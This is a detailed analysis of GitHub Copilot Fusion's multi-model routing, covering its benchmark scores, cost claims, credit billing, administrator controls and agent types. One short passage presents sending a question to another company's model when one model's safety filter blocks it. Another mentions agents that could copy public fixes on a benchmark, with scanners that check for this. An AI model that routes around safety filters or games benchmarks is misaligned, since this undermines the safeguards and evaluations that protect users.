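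Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argued against mixing different models in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. In a mixture of agents, several models propose answers and another model combines them. Their alternative, Self-MoA, combines repeated samples from the single best model. It beat the mixture by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday instructions, and by an average of 3.8% across tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code. They explain that mixing models adds diversity but often lowers average quality, which can matter more. Mixing could still help when the models were about equally good and had different strengths. None of these tests involved an agent working on a repository, but the result is a good reason to ask for a same-model control whenever a company credits its gains to diversity.

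The best argument for using different models in coding is that one model can get stuck on a wrong idea. Sakana describes a bug in Teleport, a remote-access program, that produced an error when a user added a second login device. Opus traced the error through the server code without finding the cause. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 start afresh, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the client program. Opus used that finding to write the fix. However, Sakana chose this example, and a fresh Opus run might also have found the fault.

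Developers disagree about whether a critic has to come from a different company than the model it reviews. In a Hacker News discussion of HydraFusion that qainsights (2026) started, one commenter said his team's experiments gave better results with OpenAI and Anthropic models together than with either company's models alone. Another commenter uses one copy of Opus 5 to edit articles and a second copy to approve them, and the second had rejected 27 of 187. He thinks a critic mainly needs to have different input and not to have written the text it reviews. His figures show that a model will reject work from a copy of itself, but not whether those rejections were correct.

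Using several companies' models also helps when one model's safety filter blocks a legitimate security question. A copy of that model will probably be blocked too, but another company's model may answer.

### How well a judge can choose

Sakana AI criticises systems like OpenRouter's for always using the same model to produce the final answer, arguing that they struggle to outperform that model on subjects it handles badly. Fugu-Ultra chooses the final model to suit the question. That is sensible, but OpenRouter's results suggest that a fixed choice does less harm than Sakana implies, at least on research tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone and 64.7% when it merged the answers of three cheaper models.

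A system that chooses badly among its models can do worse than one of those models alone. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and changes to real software projects, Fugu scored 59.0% while Opus 4.8, a member of its pool, scored 69.2%, so always choosing Opus should have been much better. Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7%, above Opus. Sakana mostly took its rivals' scores from their makers and ran its own models in a minimal harness, so differences between harnesses may explain part of either gap. The scores date from June, and Sakana has since updated the pool and retrained the coordinators, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*.

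A judge can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a research report. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 built a package server and confirmed that it responded. Opus then found that the response came from a leftover server process. A critic without tools, like the one in GitHub's September preview, could hardly have discovered that.

### What the extra calls buy

LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different companies' models, tested parallel fusion on a coding agent in *Model Fusion*. On nearly every turn of 21 Terminal-Bench tasks, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed what to do next, and Fable merged the proposals. The combination solved 14 tasks, while Fable alone solved 9.

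The total bill rose by 36%, from $67.13 to $91.64, but the cost per solved task fell from $7.46 to $6.55. The agent needed 169 turns instead of 395, presumably because merged proposals were more often right. The median turn took 30 seconds instead of 6, and the median task took eight minutes instead of five. Fusion also failed one task that Fable had solved, because it ran out of time.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two setups differed on seven tasks, and fusion won six of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in eight. LiteLLM itself calls the result directional. LiteLLM also didn't test three copies of Fable, so the gain could again come from extra attempts. Fable by itself solved both the package-server task and another that Sakana had used to demonstrate GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 working together, so a stronger single model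 can make some of these combinations unnecessary.

There is better evidence that dividing the work saves money. In Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 at $2.68 per task on FrontierCode, a benchmark the company designed to measure whether code is fit to merge. Devin Fusion scored 63.2 at $1.43 per task, which is 47% less.

The same figures show that a cheaper model doesn't always save money. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per output token as Opus 5, yet Opus 5 cost more per task, at $3.51. Opus 5 used more tokens and had a higher rate for cached text, which made up over 95% of the tokens for both models. The cost of a system that combines models therefore depends heavily on how many of them read the same repository.

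## What the benchmarks show about quality and cost

GitHub's main claim is that Copilot Fusion performs nearly as well as the best coding agents at about half the cost. In its launch notice, GitHub bases this on a test by Artificial Analysis, so the claim has better support than most figures in a product launch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has since quoted savings of up to 77% and up to 67% from other tests.

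### What the index asks of an agent

Artificial Analysis ranks coding agents by its Coding Agent Index, the unweighted average of an agent's scores on three benchmarks. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. Fusion's October result is from version 2.0.

One part, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 command-line tasks in software engineering, system administration, security, machine learning and scientific computing. The Terminal-Bench project allows eight hours per task and uses automatic tests to check whether the agent succeeded. Some of the work is very different from ordinary programming. Version 3.0, which the project trimmed to make 4.0, involved musical scores and CAD files as well as code.

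FrontierCode is Cognition's test of whether code is fit to merge. Its tasks are changes to real open-source projects, and the October index used a version with 100 of them. A leap-year fix that gives the right answer for 2100 could still fail if it is too badly written to merge.

The third part, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, has 124 questions about how the code in a repository behaves. The agent has to trace the code and explain it without changing any files. A language model marks each answer against about ten criteria per question, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. This makes the scores look low. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 58% of the questions.

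Agents try every task three times. The three benchmarks count equally despite their different sizes, so one terminal task affects the index almost twice as much as one repository question.

### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task from the tokens that the agent used in each attempt, priced at the model providers' list rates. It averages the costs across the attempts at each task, then across the tasks in each benchmark, and finally across the three benchmarks.

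This measures model use, but a customer's bill also depends on the plan and any discounts. It includes failed attempts, so an agent that gives up early can look cheap. It leaves out the time a programmer spends checking or repairing the work.

### A two-point gap at half the price

Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports the October test, in which Fusion ran at the Max setting in Copilot CLI. The comparison included Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its own Max setting and Devin Fusion, which combined Opus 5.5 Max with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

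| System | Index | FrontierCode | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | 51 | $5.59 | 7.2 million |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | about 62 | 56 | $11.42 | about 14 million |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | 54 | $8.00 | about 10 million |

Copilot Fusion therefore cost 51% less than Claude Code and 30% less than Devin Fusion. GitHub's claim of "about half" is accurate for Claude Code, but Devin Fusion, which also combines models, got the same score as Claude Code at a much lower cost, so Copilot Fusion's advantage over it is smaller.

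Fusion scored 71 on Terminal-Bench, 51 on FrontierCode and 57 on the repository questions, a rounded average of 60. Its Terminal-Bench score was the highest in the comparison and offset its weaker results on the other two. On FrontierCode, the benchmark closest to what most programmers want from a coding agent, it scored five points below Claude Code.

The totals also give a rough estimate of the gap on repository questions. Claude Code's index of 62 means that its three scores add up to about 186, or 7 more than Fusion's. FrontierCode accounts for 5 of those points, which leaves about 2 for the other two tests combined. Since Fusion was ahead on the terminal tasks, it must have been behind on repository questions by that lead plus about 2 points, allowing for rounding.

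Claude Code beat both Copilot Fusion and Devin on FrontierCode, so any bias towards Devin can't explain Copilot Fusion's deficit, even though Cognition makes both Devin and the benchmark.

The cost of a failure determines whether Fusion's saving is worth its lower score. Over 100 tasks, Fusion saves $583 compared with Claude Code. If a two-point gap means two more failures, Fusion is the better deal unless each extra failure costs more than about $290. On work like FrontierCode, with five more failures and the same saving, the break-even point falls to about $117. Paying a programmer to spend an hour or two repairing a bad change could cost that much.

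The two-point gap may also be partly luck. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard for that benchmark, gives most scores a margin of about three points for variation between runs. If the other two parts of the index vary as much, the difference between two index scores has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the October test is consistent with a tie on overall quality. The cost difference is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

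### Where the saving came from

Dividing cost by tokens gives about 78 cents per million tokens for Fusion, about the same for Devin Fusion, and about 79 cents for Claude Code. Fusion was cheaper because it used about half as many tokens, not because it gave work to cheaper models. Franzen concluded more cautiously that the savings came at least partly from doing less model work.

There are two likely reasons for the lower token use. Copilot CLI may send less text to the models than Claude Code does, or Fusion may choose models that need fewer tokens. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code used 8.0 billion tokens over a full evaluation, while GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex used 1.5 billion. But Astra's tokens cost nearly four times as much on average. If Fusion gave some tasks to Astra and others to cheap models, it could use far fewer tokens at about the same average price per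 token.

The October test can't separate these explanations because Fusion and its rival ran in different harnesses, and the choice of harness can change scores a lot. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-5.4 solved 77.3% of tasks in Codex but only 54.8% in Terminus 2, the benchmark project's own harness.

GitHub compared harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that Copilot CLI did as well as the model makers' own harnesses or better. A developer who uses Copilot CLI with a single model may therefore get some of Fusion's saving without turning Fusion on. The October article doesn't include the obvious control, which is Opus 5.5 Max running alone in Copilot CLI on the same index.

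GitHub's September tests partly answer this objection. HydraFusion and a single model had the same tools and limits, and HydraFusion was still much cheaper. Someone choosing between two complete products may also not care whether the savings come from the harness or the choice of models, which matters mainly to people who want to know whether orchestration works.

### HydraFusion's September results

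In September, GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks. DeepSWE contains difficult repairs and changes in large code bases, and CheckpointBench replays real Copilot sessions.

| Benchmark | Quality compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

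The saving was smallest on DeepSWE, perhaps because its tasks are harder and more of them needed a strong model.

GitHub had tuned HydraFusion on these three benchmarks, and it reported only the best configuration. Selecting the best result inflates the reported score, even if the tuning did not fit the policy to particular tasks. If ten configurations are equally good and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the ten scores will average about three points above the true level. That would remove more than half of HydraFusion's 4.9-point lead on Terminal-Bench. This version of Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the whole lead is between four and five tasks.

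Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were also close to the ceiling, as GitHub acknowledged. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, updated on 1 October, the top four models scored between 85% and 88%. A 4.9-point lead near the ceiling can still reflect a large difference in ability, provided that the lead is real. The Terminal-Bench project found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also 4.9 points apart on version 2.1, but 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0.

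The October index is a better check because GitHub did not choose the tasks. FrontierCode's tasks are not public, and GitHub did not list FrontierCode or SWE-Atlas among the benchmarks it used to tune HydraFusion. Fusion's savings remained large on the index, which is strong evidence that they did not come only from tuning.

The quality results are less reassuring. Fusion led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, after GitHub had tuned it on version 2.1, but trailed on FrontierCode, which GitHub apparently hadn't used for tuning. The tasks in 4.0 are different and harder than those in 2.1, so GitHub can't simply have fitted Fusion to the answers, but it may have fitted it to that kind of work.

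A more favourable explanation is that terminal tasks often let an agent check its own work by running something, which gives a judge or critic good evidence. It is harder to check whether a maintainer would merge a change. Under either explanation, it is reasonable to expect more from Fusion on work that has clear tests.

### The Terminal-Bench lead and the expensive baseline

On 17 November, GitHub announced that Fusion Max ranked first on the public Terminal-Bench 4.1 leaderboard. Fusion Max solved 71.2% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each solved 65.8%. GitHub said it cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2. Version 4.1 has the same tasks as 4.0 with corrected grading.

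This is the best evidence that Fusion can beat a strong single model. The scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks (330 in total), so the 5.4-point lead probably represents about 18 more successful attempts. If Fusion's score varies between runs about as much as Opus's did on version 4.0, the margin of error on the lead is about 4.4 points, slightly less than the lead itself.

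Some of that lead may come from avoiding refusals. The Terminal-Bench project found that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 were models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit. Fusion could send some of those tasks to another company's model, which would be useful but would provide little evidence on whether several models reason better together.

The 88% saving mostly reflects how expensive Fable 5.2 was. If Fusion cost 57% less than Opus and 88% less than Fable, then Fable cost about three and a half times as much as Opus for the same score.

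Opus 5.5 at Max is expensive to run. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0, it solved 64.8% of tasks, and the full evaluation cost about $4,700. GPT-6.1 Sol, also at its highest effort, solved 58.2% for about $600. Choosing a different single model therefore cut the cost by 87% without any orchestration.

If GitHub's 57% refers to the same Opus run, evaluating Fusion cost about $2,000. Each solved attempt then cost about $3 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $9 with Fusion and $22 with Opus. Sol's score comes from the older grading, but the difference in grading is unlikely to change the order. A developer who can easily tell when an agent has failed might do best to start with Sol and use Fusion for whatever Sol can't solve.

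In GitHub's defence, a system that aims for the highest quality should be compared with the strongest models, and Fusion Max's solve rate was about 13 points higher than Sol's. In the September tests, every model ran at a medium reasoning level, and Fusion still saved 36% to 67%, so its savings don't depend entirely on comparison with a model at its maximum reasoning level. But "half the cost" means half the cost of one of the most expensive ways to write code, and a developer who already uses a cheap model may pay more with Fusion Max.

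### First place in December

By early December, Fusion led the Coding Agent Index. 凤凰网's *超过Claude、GPT拿下AI编程榜第一，微软Copilot Fusion什么来头？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores on version 2.1: 60 for Fusion Max in Copilot CLI, 59 for Gemini 4 Neon in Google's Antigravity CLI and 58 for Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. Fusion cost $4.13 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 Max in Claude Code.

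Fusion also scored 60 in October, but the two scores measure different things. In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis moved to the corrected Terminal-Bench grading and replaced its FrontierCode test with a new 132-task version. A change in the new FrontierCode test scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. The agents have internet access and the projects are public, so an agent could look up the original fix instead of writing its own. A scanner and a second model now search each attempt for signs of this.

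Fusion still led only on the terminal tasks, with about 71%. Its other two scores must average about 54 or 55, much as they did in October. If the gap on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard also applies to the index, the terminal tasks account for about 1.8 points of Fusion's two-point lead over Fable 5.2. Fusion's first place is little reason for a team to choose it if the team's work resembles the tasks in FrontierCode.

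The fall in Fusion's cost from $5.59 to $4.13 is also hard to interpret. GitHub added models on 17 November and may have improved the routing, but Artificial Analysis changed its tasks and how it calculates cost at about the same time. 凤凰网 warns against comparing the old and new scores, and concludes that the public data can't show which product update put Fusion in first place.

Artificial Analysis previously calculated costs using the amount of text that model providers read from their caches during the test. Now it generally combines the token counts with each model's typical rate of cache use. This makes the cost figures steadier, but a system that switches between models may reuse less cached text than is typical for any of them.

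At a hypothetical price of $5 per million new tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones, a million input tokens cost about 73 cents if 95% come from the cache and $1.18 if 85% do. The new method could therefore make Fusion look cheaper than it is. Artificial Analysis makes exceptions, such as using the recorded cost when it can't rebuild the token counts from an agent's logs, but it doesn't specify in its methodology whether any exception applies to Fusion. Fusion is also designed to avoid unnecessary switches, and fewer switches would reduce any error.

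### Savings of 51%, 67% and 77%

At the October launch, Nadella claimed that Fusion delivers frontier-level quality 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this claim alongside a more modest one, "half the cost", from Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive who announced Fusion. Franzen traced the 77% to GitHub's own tests on DeepSWE, which ran in Copilot's harness. In those tests, Fusion High and Max scored up to 8.7 points higher than comparable configurations of leading models and cost up to 77% less. These two maximums may come from different comparisons.

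In September, HydraFusion scored 1.5 points below Opus 5 on DeepSWE and cost 36% less. GitHub may have greatly improved the system in eight weeks, but it may also have changed the models or settings used in the comparison. GitHub had also tuned HydraFusion on three benchmarks, including DeepSWE.

In December, Nadella wrote on X that Fusion was first on the index and cost up to 67% less per task. The 67% matches the difference between $4.13 and $12.61, so it is an average over the index's tasks, and "up to" means that the saving depends on which rival Fusion is compared with. This figure is unrelated to the 67% that GitHub reported for HydraFusion in September.

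| Saving | Test | Compared with | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | GitHub, September, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus 5, medium effort | Result of the best tuned configuration |
| 51% | Artificial Analysis, October, index 2.0 | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Average |
| Up to 77% | GitHub, October, DeepSWE | Comparable leading models in Copilot's harness | Maximum |
| 57% | Public leaderboard, November, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Opus 5.5 | Result on one benchmark |
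| Up to 67% | Artificial Analysis, December, index 2.1 | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Average against one expensive rival |

The 51% figure is the most useful of these for judging the product as GitHub launched it, because an outside company measured it over three kinds of work. The December figure is newer and has the same advantage, but it compares Fusion's cost only with that of Opus 5.5. Fusion's nearest rivals in the ranking were Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2, and the figure doesn't show how much a developer would save by choosing Fusion over either of them.

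The time saving has weaker support. GitHub's launch notice presents "about 40% less time per task" as part of the October index result, but as Franzen noticed, the article by Artificial Analysis contains no completion times. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* does chart the average time per task, including time spent running tools. GitHub may have taken its figure from that data, but GitHub made the comparison itself.

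A saving of that size is plausible, since an agent that uses half as many tokens should usually finish sooner. But the rival was set to its highest effort, as in the cost comparison, and that setting tends to be slow. Times may also vary widely around the average, since a task that escalates may take longer than with Opus alone.

### Lower settings, long sessions and users' own tests

All the results from outside GitHub are for Fusion Max. GitHub's DeepSWE tests also covered High, but there are no published scores for Standard, which doesn't combine models. A developer on Standard shouldn't expect a score of 60, and may save either more or less than half the cost.

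The benchmarks also differ from the way many people work. Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode give an agent one well-defined task and grade the result. In an ordinary session, the developer looks at the first attempt, changes her mind about the date format, asks for a test and then reports a new bug. GitHub said the September preview still needed work on this kind of session.

CheckpointBench is the best available answer to this concern. Its conversations have several turns, and HydraFusion almost matched Opus 5 on it. But GitHub tuned HydraFusion on the same benchmark, and a replayed conversation can't fully reproduce how a person reacts to what the agent has just done. GitHub has not published a CheckpointBench result for the released product.

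The AT&T engineer quoted in GitHub's launch notice says Fusion Standard has improved token efficiency across the company. A Microsoft engineer who tried HydraFusion before its release rated its reasoning as equal to or better than that of Opus. Neither engineer gives figures, and GitHub selected both quotations.

A team could run its own test by giving the same past tasks to Fusion and to its current model. A hundred tasks would probably be enough to show whether Fusion halves the cost, but comparing quality would take many more. If one system succeeds and the other fails on a fifth of the tasks, the team would need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in success rate, and nearly 4,000 for a two-point difference. Few teams have that many tasks with known answers, so most will be able to measure Fusion's savings long before they can tell whether it writes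 worse code.

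## What Copilot Fusion costs and who controls it

Copilot Fusion has no fixed price. GitHub bills for every model used on a request at that model's standard rate, so customers also pay for judges, critics and any drafts that a cascade discards. For a limited time, subscribers on paid plans get 30% off model costs.

### AI credits

GitHub charges for model use in AI credits, each worth one US cent. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists separate rates for new input, text that a model rereads from its cache, and output. Many models also have a rate for writing text to the cache. GitHub multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and converts the total into credits.

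Before this system replaced premium requests in June, subscribers who ran out of requests could still use simple models such as GPT-5 mini at no extra charge, according to heise online's *GitHub removes free models from Copilot plans*. Now, subscribers who run out of credits have to buy more, upgrade or wait for the next month.

The monthly allowance depends on the plan. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* gives the figures for individual subscribers, and SAMexpert's licensing guide gives those for companies.

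| Copilot plan | Monthly price | Value of included credits |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | $200 |
| Business | $19 per user | $19 per user |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39 per user |

The Max plan is unrelated to Fusion's Max effort level. Individuals get credits worth more than they pay, but GitHub reserves the right to change the extra amount, and unused credits expire at the end of the month. Companies get credits equal in value to what they pay, in a single pool shared by their employees.

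DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) describes a three-month summer promotion that gave each Business user $30 of credits and each Enterprise user $70. A company with 100 Business seats and $2,500 of usage a month would have paid $1,900 in August, during the promotion, and $2,500 in September, after it ended.

These allowances run out quickly on large tasks. A Business user's $19 would cover four tasks, or six with the discount, at the $4.13 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Fusion Max by December. Everyday requests are usually much smaller, and GitHub says a quick question to a lightweight model may cost a fraction of a credit.

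### Two bills for one request

Suppose a developer asks Fusion to add time zones to the calendar program, and Fusion chooses a cascade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes the draft, GPT-6 Sol judges it, and Claude Opus 5.5 takes over if the judge rejects it. All three models have appeared in Fusion's pool, but GitHub doesn't publish their roles, so this arrangement is invented. The token counts are also invented, but the rates come from GitHub's price list in late November.

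Over a whole session, Sonnet makes a few dozen calls, in which it rereads 3 million tokens from its cache, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 40,000. The new tokens it reads cost $2.50 per million because the model stores them in the cache for later calls. The judge reads the draft once and writes a short verdict. If Opus has to start over, it uses as many tokens as Sonnet did.

| Step | Cached text | New text | Output | Total |
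|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 drafts | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol judges | none | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Opus 5.5 starts over | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $2.40 |

If the judge accepts the draft, the request costs $1.30 at standard rates, or 91 credits after the discount. If the task escalates, it costs $3.70, or 259 credits after the discount. Choosing Opus by hand would cost 240 credits because the Fusion discount wouldn't apply.

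Because of the current discount, a failed cascade costs this developer only 19 credits more than going straight to Opus. Without the discount, it would cost 130 credits more.

With the discount, the cascade costs less on average than Opus alone if the judge accepts more than 11% of the cheap model's drafts, compared with 54% at full price. If the judge accepts 30%, the average cost is $2.09 now and will be $2.98 when the discount ends, compared with $2.40 for Opus. A company that tests Fusion this winter should compare costs at standard rates by adding about 43% to what it paid for Fusion.

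When the developer presses Enter, she can't know which bill she will get. Fusion has not yet chosen a workflow, and if it chooses a cascade, the judge's decision will depend on a draft that doesn't exist yet. Token use is hard to predict even with a single model, because an agent may find the right file immediately or search for an hour. Some rates also depend on request length. GPT-6 Astra's input rates double, and its output rate rises by half, when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens.

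If she picked a model by hand, she would know the rates but not the number of tokens, so some of this uncertainty would remain. A session limit protects her more because it caps what an agent may spend on a task, but the agent may reach the limit before it finishes.

If she then asks Copilot to review the pull request, GitHub charges separately. It estimates an average of $0.25 for a Lite review, $1.50 for a Balanced one and $10 for a Max one. A Balanced review would cost more than the successful cascade that wrote the code. Since June, reviews have also used Actions minutes (GitHub, 2026), which are units of computing time on the service that runs a project's automated checks.

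### Copilot without seats

Constantin reports that under the 28 October offer, customers on GitHub Enterprise, the company's hosting plan for large organisations, can use Copilot without buying seats and pay only for the credits they use. (Copilot Enterprise, the $39 plan in the table, is a different product.) For now, customers have to arrange this through GitHub's sales team, but GitHub plans to let them sign up themselves. Existing Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers can keep their plans or switch.

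A Business seat costs $19 and includes $19 of credits, so the seat price is a minimum payment. A company that allows extra spending pays the total price of its seats or the total value of its usage at GitHub's rates, whichever is larger. Under the new offer, it pays only for its usage, assuming the usual price of one cent per credit.

Companies where many people use Copilot occasionally benefit most. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees with access each use $60 of credits a month and the rest use $2 each. Their usage comes to $13,600, but 1,000 Business seats cost $19,000. If the 200 heavy users each used $100 instead, the company would pay $21,600 under either arrangement.

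GitHub stopped subsidising heavy users of agents in June, but their company's shared pool still helps them. Kruczek, who writes a newsletter series on Copilot, points out that light users now unknowingly subsidise heavy ones, and that the pool can run out three weeks into the month.

The new offer is less attractive to a finance department that wants the same bill every month. A company with seats can turn off paid usage, which keeps its bill from exceeding the seat fees but means developers have to stop when the prepaid pool of credits is empty. A company without seats has no such pool and has to rely on spending limits. It is also unclear how GitHub treats code completions under the offer. Completions are unlimited on paid plans and use no credits. If they are also free under the new offer, a company whose programmers mostly use completions could save nearly the whole seat price.

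### Choosing the models

Fusion can choose only from models that administrators have enabled in the company's model policies, which control the models employees can use in Copilot. Enterprise administrators can also see the list of models that Fusion picks from.

A company may restrict a model because of data retention as well as price. Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default, according to GitHub (2026), so a company's prompts and code may stay on someone else's servers after the task is done. On Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, Fable 5.2 is off until an administrator enables it. If GitHub adds Fable 5.2 to Fusion's pool, Fusion won't automatically send it code from companies that have left it off.

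An administrator can also disable a model for Fusion alone. For example, a company might let developers select Opus 5.5 themselves for difficult work but stop Fusion from escalating to it. This caps the price per token when developers use Fusion, but not the number of tokens.

If a company allows only Anthropic's models, Fusion can't use a critic from another model family, and if it blocks the strongest models, cascades can only escalate to weaker ones. Franzen notes that the models Fusion uses can vary with an organisation's policies, so the benchmark results may not apply to a company with these restrictions.

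Administrators can also make Fusion the default for their developers, at any of the three effort levels. The level they choose greatly affects the bill. A company that sets everyone to Max to be safe may use expensive models for much of its simple work, a habit that automatic model choice is supposed to end.

### Budgets

The model settings limit the cost per token, while budgets limit the total. According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, Copilot first checks the user's own budget and refuses the request if nothing is left. Otherwise, the request uses the shared pool. When the pool is empty, GitHub charges for the extra credits and checks the budget of the user's cost centre (a group such as a department), or the budget of the whole enterprise if the user doesn't belong to one.

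The enterprise budget covers only spending beyond the pool, so a company with 400 Business seats and a $5,000 budget could pay $12,600, with $7,600 for the seats and $5,000 for additional usage. When spending reaches an enterprise or cost-centre budget, GitHub sends a notification and continues to charge unless the administrator has turned on "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". A user's own budget always stops usage.

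Fusion makes it harder to set a user's budget, because similar requests can cost very different amounts. In the time-zone example, a $20 monthly budget covers 21 cascades that succeed or 7 that escalate. Since GitHub has no automatic fallback to cheaper models, a developer who reaches her limit loses chat and agents but keeps code completions. Chat and agents return the next month or when an administrator raises the limit.

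GitHub has added finer controls over the year that let an administrator set one budget that applies to each person in a cost centre, and assign a team's usage to a cost centre automatically. A company could give the team working on its hardest code $200 per person and everyone else $20, without editing each account.

### Does automatic choice save money?

The main customer evidence for this is still a statement by Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T, who says Fusion Standard ended the habit of leaving a powerful model on. He adds that its choices have improved over time.

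At list prices, Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for new input and output, and 20 times as much for cached text. Almost any sensible router will save money for a developer who habitually uses Opus for simple tasks such as renaming variables.

AT&T could have achieved some of that saving by asking developers to start with a cheaper model and switch to a more expensive one when needed. Pokhrel doesn't compare Fusion with this simpler policy. His statement is also about Standard, which picks one model per task, so it supports routing but provides little evidence about cascades or critics.

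Automatic choice also warrants suspicion because GitHub sells model use and now decides how much of it to sell. Its incentive depends on how the customer pays. While a subscriber is within the monthly allowance, an expensive choice costs GitHub money and brings in no extra revenue, so GitHub benefits from choosing a cheaper option. Once the allowance runs out, each extra token adds revenue. Customers on the new Enterprise offer have no allowance, so every token they use adds revenue.

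More revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit, because GitHub has to pay for the models. Its terms with Anthropic and OpenAI aren't public, but it may earn more from MAI-Code-2, the Microsoft model in the Standard pool. If so, GitHub would have an incentive to choose Microsoft's model too often, which might be cheap for the customer but produce worse code.

Nothing published so far suggests that GitHub inflates its customers' bills. Fusion Max used few tokens in the October test, which would be surprising if the system were built to sell tokens. GitHub also has to compete with Claude Code and Devin, and it charges paying subscribers 30% less when they use Fusion than when they pick the same model by hand. But the discount is temporary, and a good average on a public benchmark can't show whether a particular escalation was necessary.

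To test this, a company's administrator could make Fusion Standard the default for half the developers, ask the other half to use Sonnet 5.5, and compare the bills at standard rates after a month. If Fusion costs more and the code is no better, the company can disable Fusion's most expensive models or stop using Fusion.

### Which model wrote the code?

The label under each response shows developers which models took part. This is useful while they are working, but less useful to a security team that finds a flaw six months later and wants to know which model introduced it and whether another model reviewed it.

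Administrators have a wider but less detailed view. GitHub's AI usage page groups a company's consumption by model, and GitHub says administrators can filter it by user, model, organisation or cost centre and export the data. The exported report can also identify the app responsible when an automated service uses Copilot without a signed-in person (GitHub, 2026).

If Opus accounts for 70% of a department's credits, an administrator can use these reports to find out who is using it. But GitHub's guide doesn't describe a filter that separates Fusion's use of Opus from a developer's own choice of it, or any link between a charge and a particular commit or pull request. If a developer used Sonnet, GPT-6 Sol and Opus on the same day, the report would show what she spent on each, but the security team couldn't tell from it which model wrote the faulty function.

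Finding out why Fusion chose a particular model is even harder. The September preview recorded each step, and those records contained much of what an investigator would want. But GitHub described them as a tool for engineers and has not announced a way for customers to export them.

Copilot's code review is even less transparent because GitHub selects the reviewing model automatically and doesn't disclose it. A company can therefore know every model that helped write a change but not which one reviewed it.

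A company that has to keep such records can ask developers to name the models in the pull request description, although people will forget. For its most sensitive code, it could require developers to choose a single model by hand and give up Fusion's savings on that code.

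## GitHub's coding agents and how they differ

How easily a company can trace a change also depends on which agent made it. GitHub uses the name Copilot for several agents, many of which can run the same models. They differ in where they run, what starts them, what they may change and what they hand back. Shortly before Universe 2026, the main ones were:

| Agent | Where it runs | What starts it | What it may change | What it hands back |
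|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode in an editor | The developer's computer | A prompt in the editor's chat | Files in the open project, plus whatever the commands she allows can reach | Edited files |
| Copilot CLI | Usually the developer's computer | A prompt in the terminal, or a schedule | The same, for the folder she starts it in | Edited files, or a pull request if she asks |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers | An assigned issue, a prompt, a comment or a chat message | Normally one branch of one repository | A pull request and a request for review |
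| Cloud automation | GitHub's servers | A schedule or an event in the repository | Whatever its selected tools allow | A pull request, an issue, a label or a comment |
| Copilot code review | GitHub's servers | A request for review | Nothing directly | Comments and suggested edits |
| Claude or Codex on GitHub | GitHub's servers | An assigned issue, a prompt or a comment | The same as the cloud agent | A pull request and a request for review |

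### Agents on the developer's computer

Agent mode is part of Copilot's chat in VS Code and other editors. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it makes autonomous edits directly in the developer's local environment. If she asks it to fix the leap-year bug, it changes the lines in the files she has open, and she can stop it or take over at any point. She may never push the fix or open a pull request.

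A permission setting determines how much the agent can do without asking. In its notes on the March releases of VS Code, GitHub (2026) lists three levels for a session: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. On Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and continues until it has finished. This is convenient, but a local agent works on a machine that may also hold passwords and other projects. According to GitHub, a local sandbox reduces the risk by restricting the files, network connections and credentials that the agent's tools can reach.

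Copilot CLI does much the same work from a terminal, and since June it has been able to repeat a prompt on a schedule.

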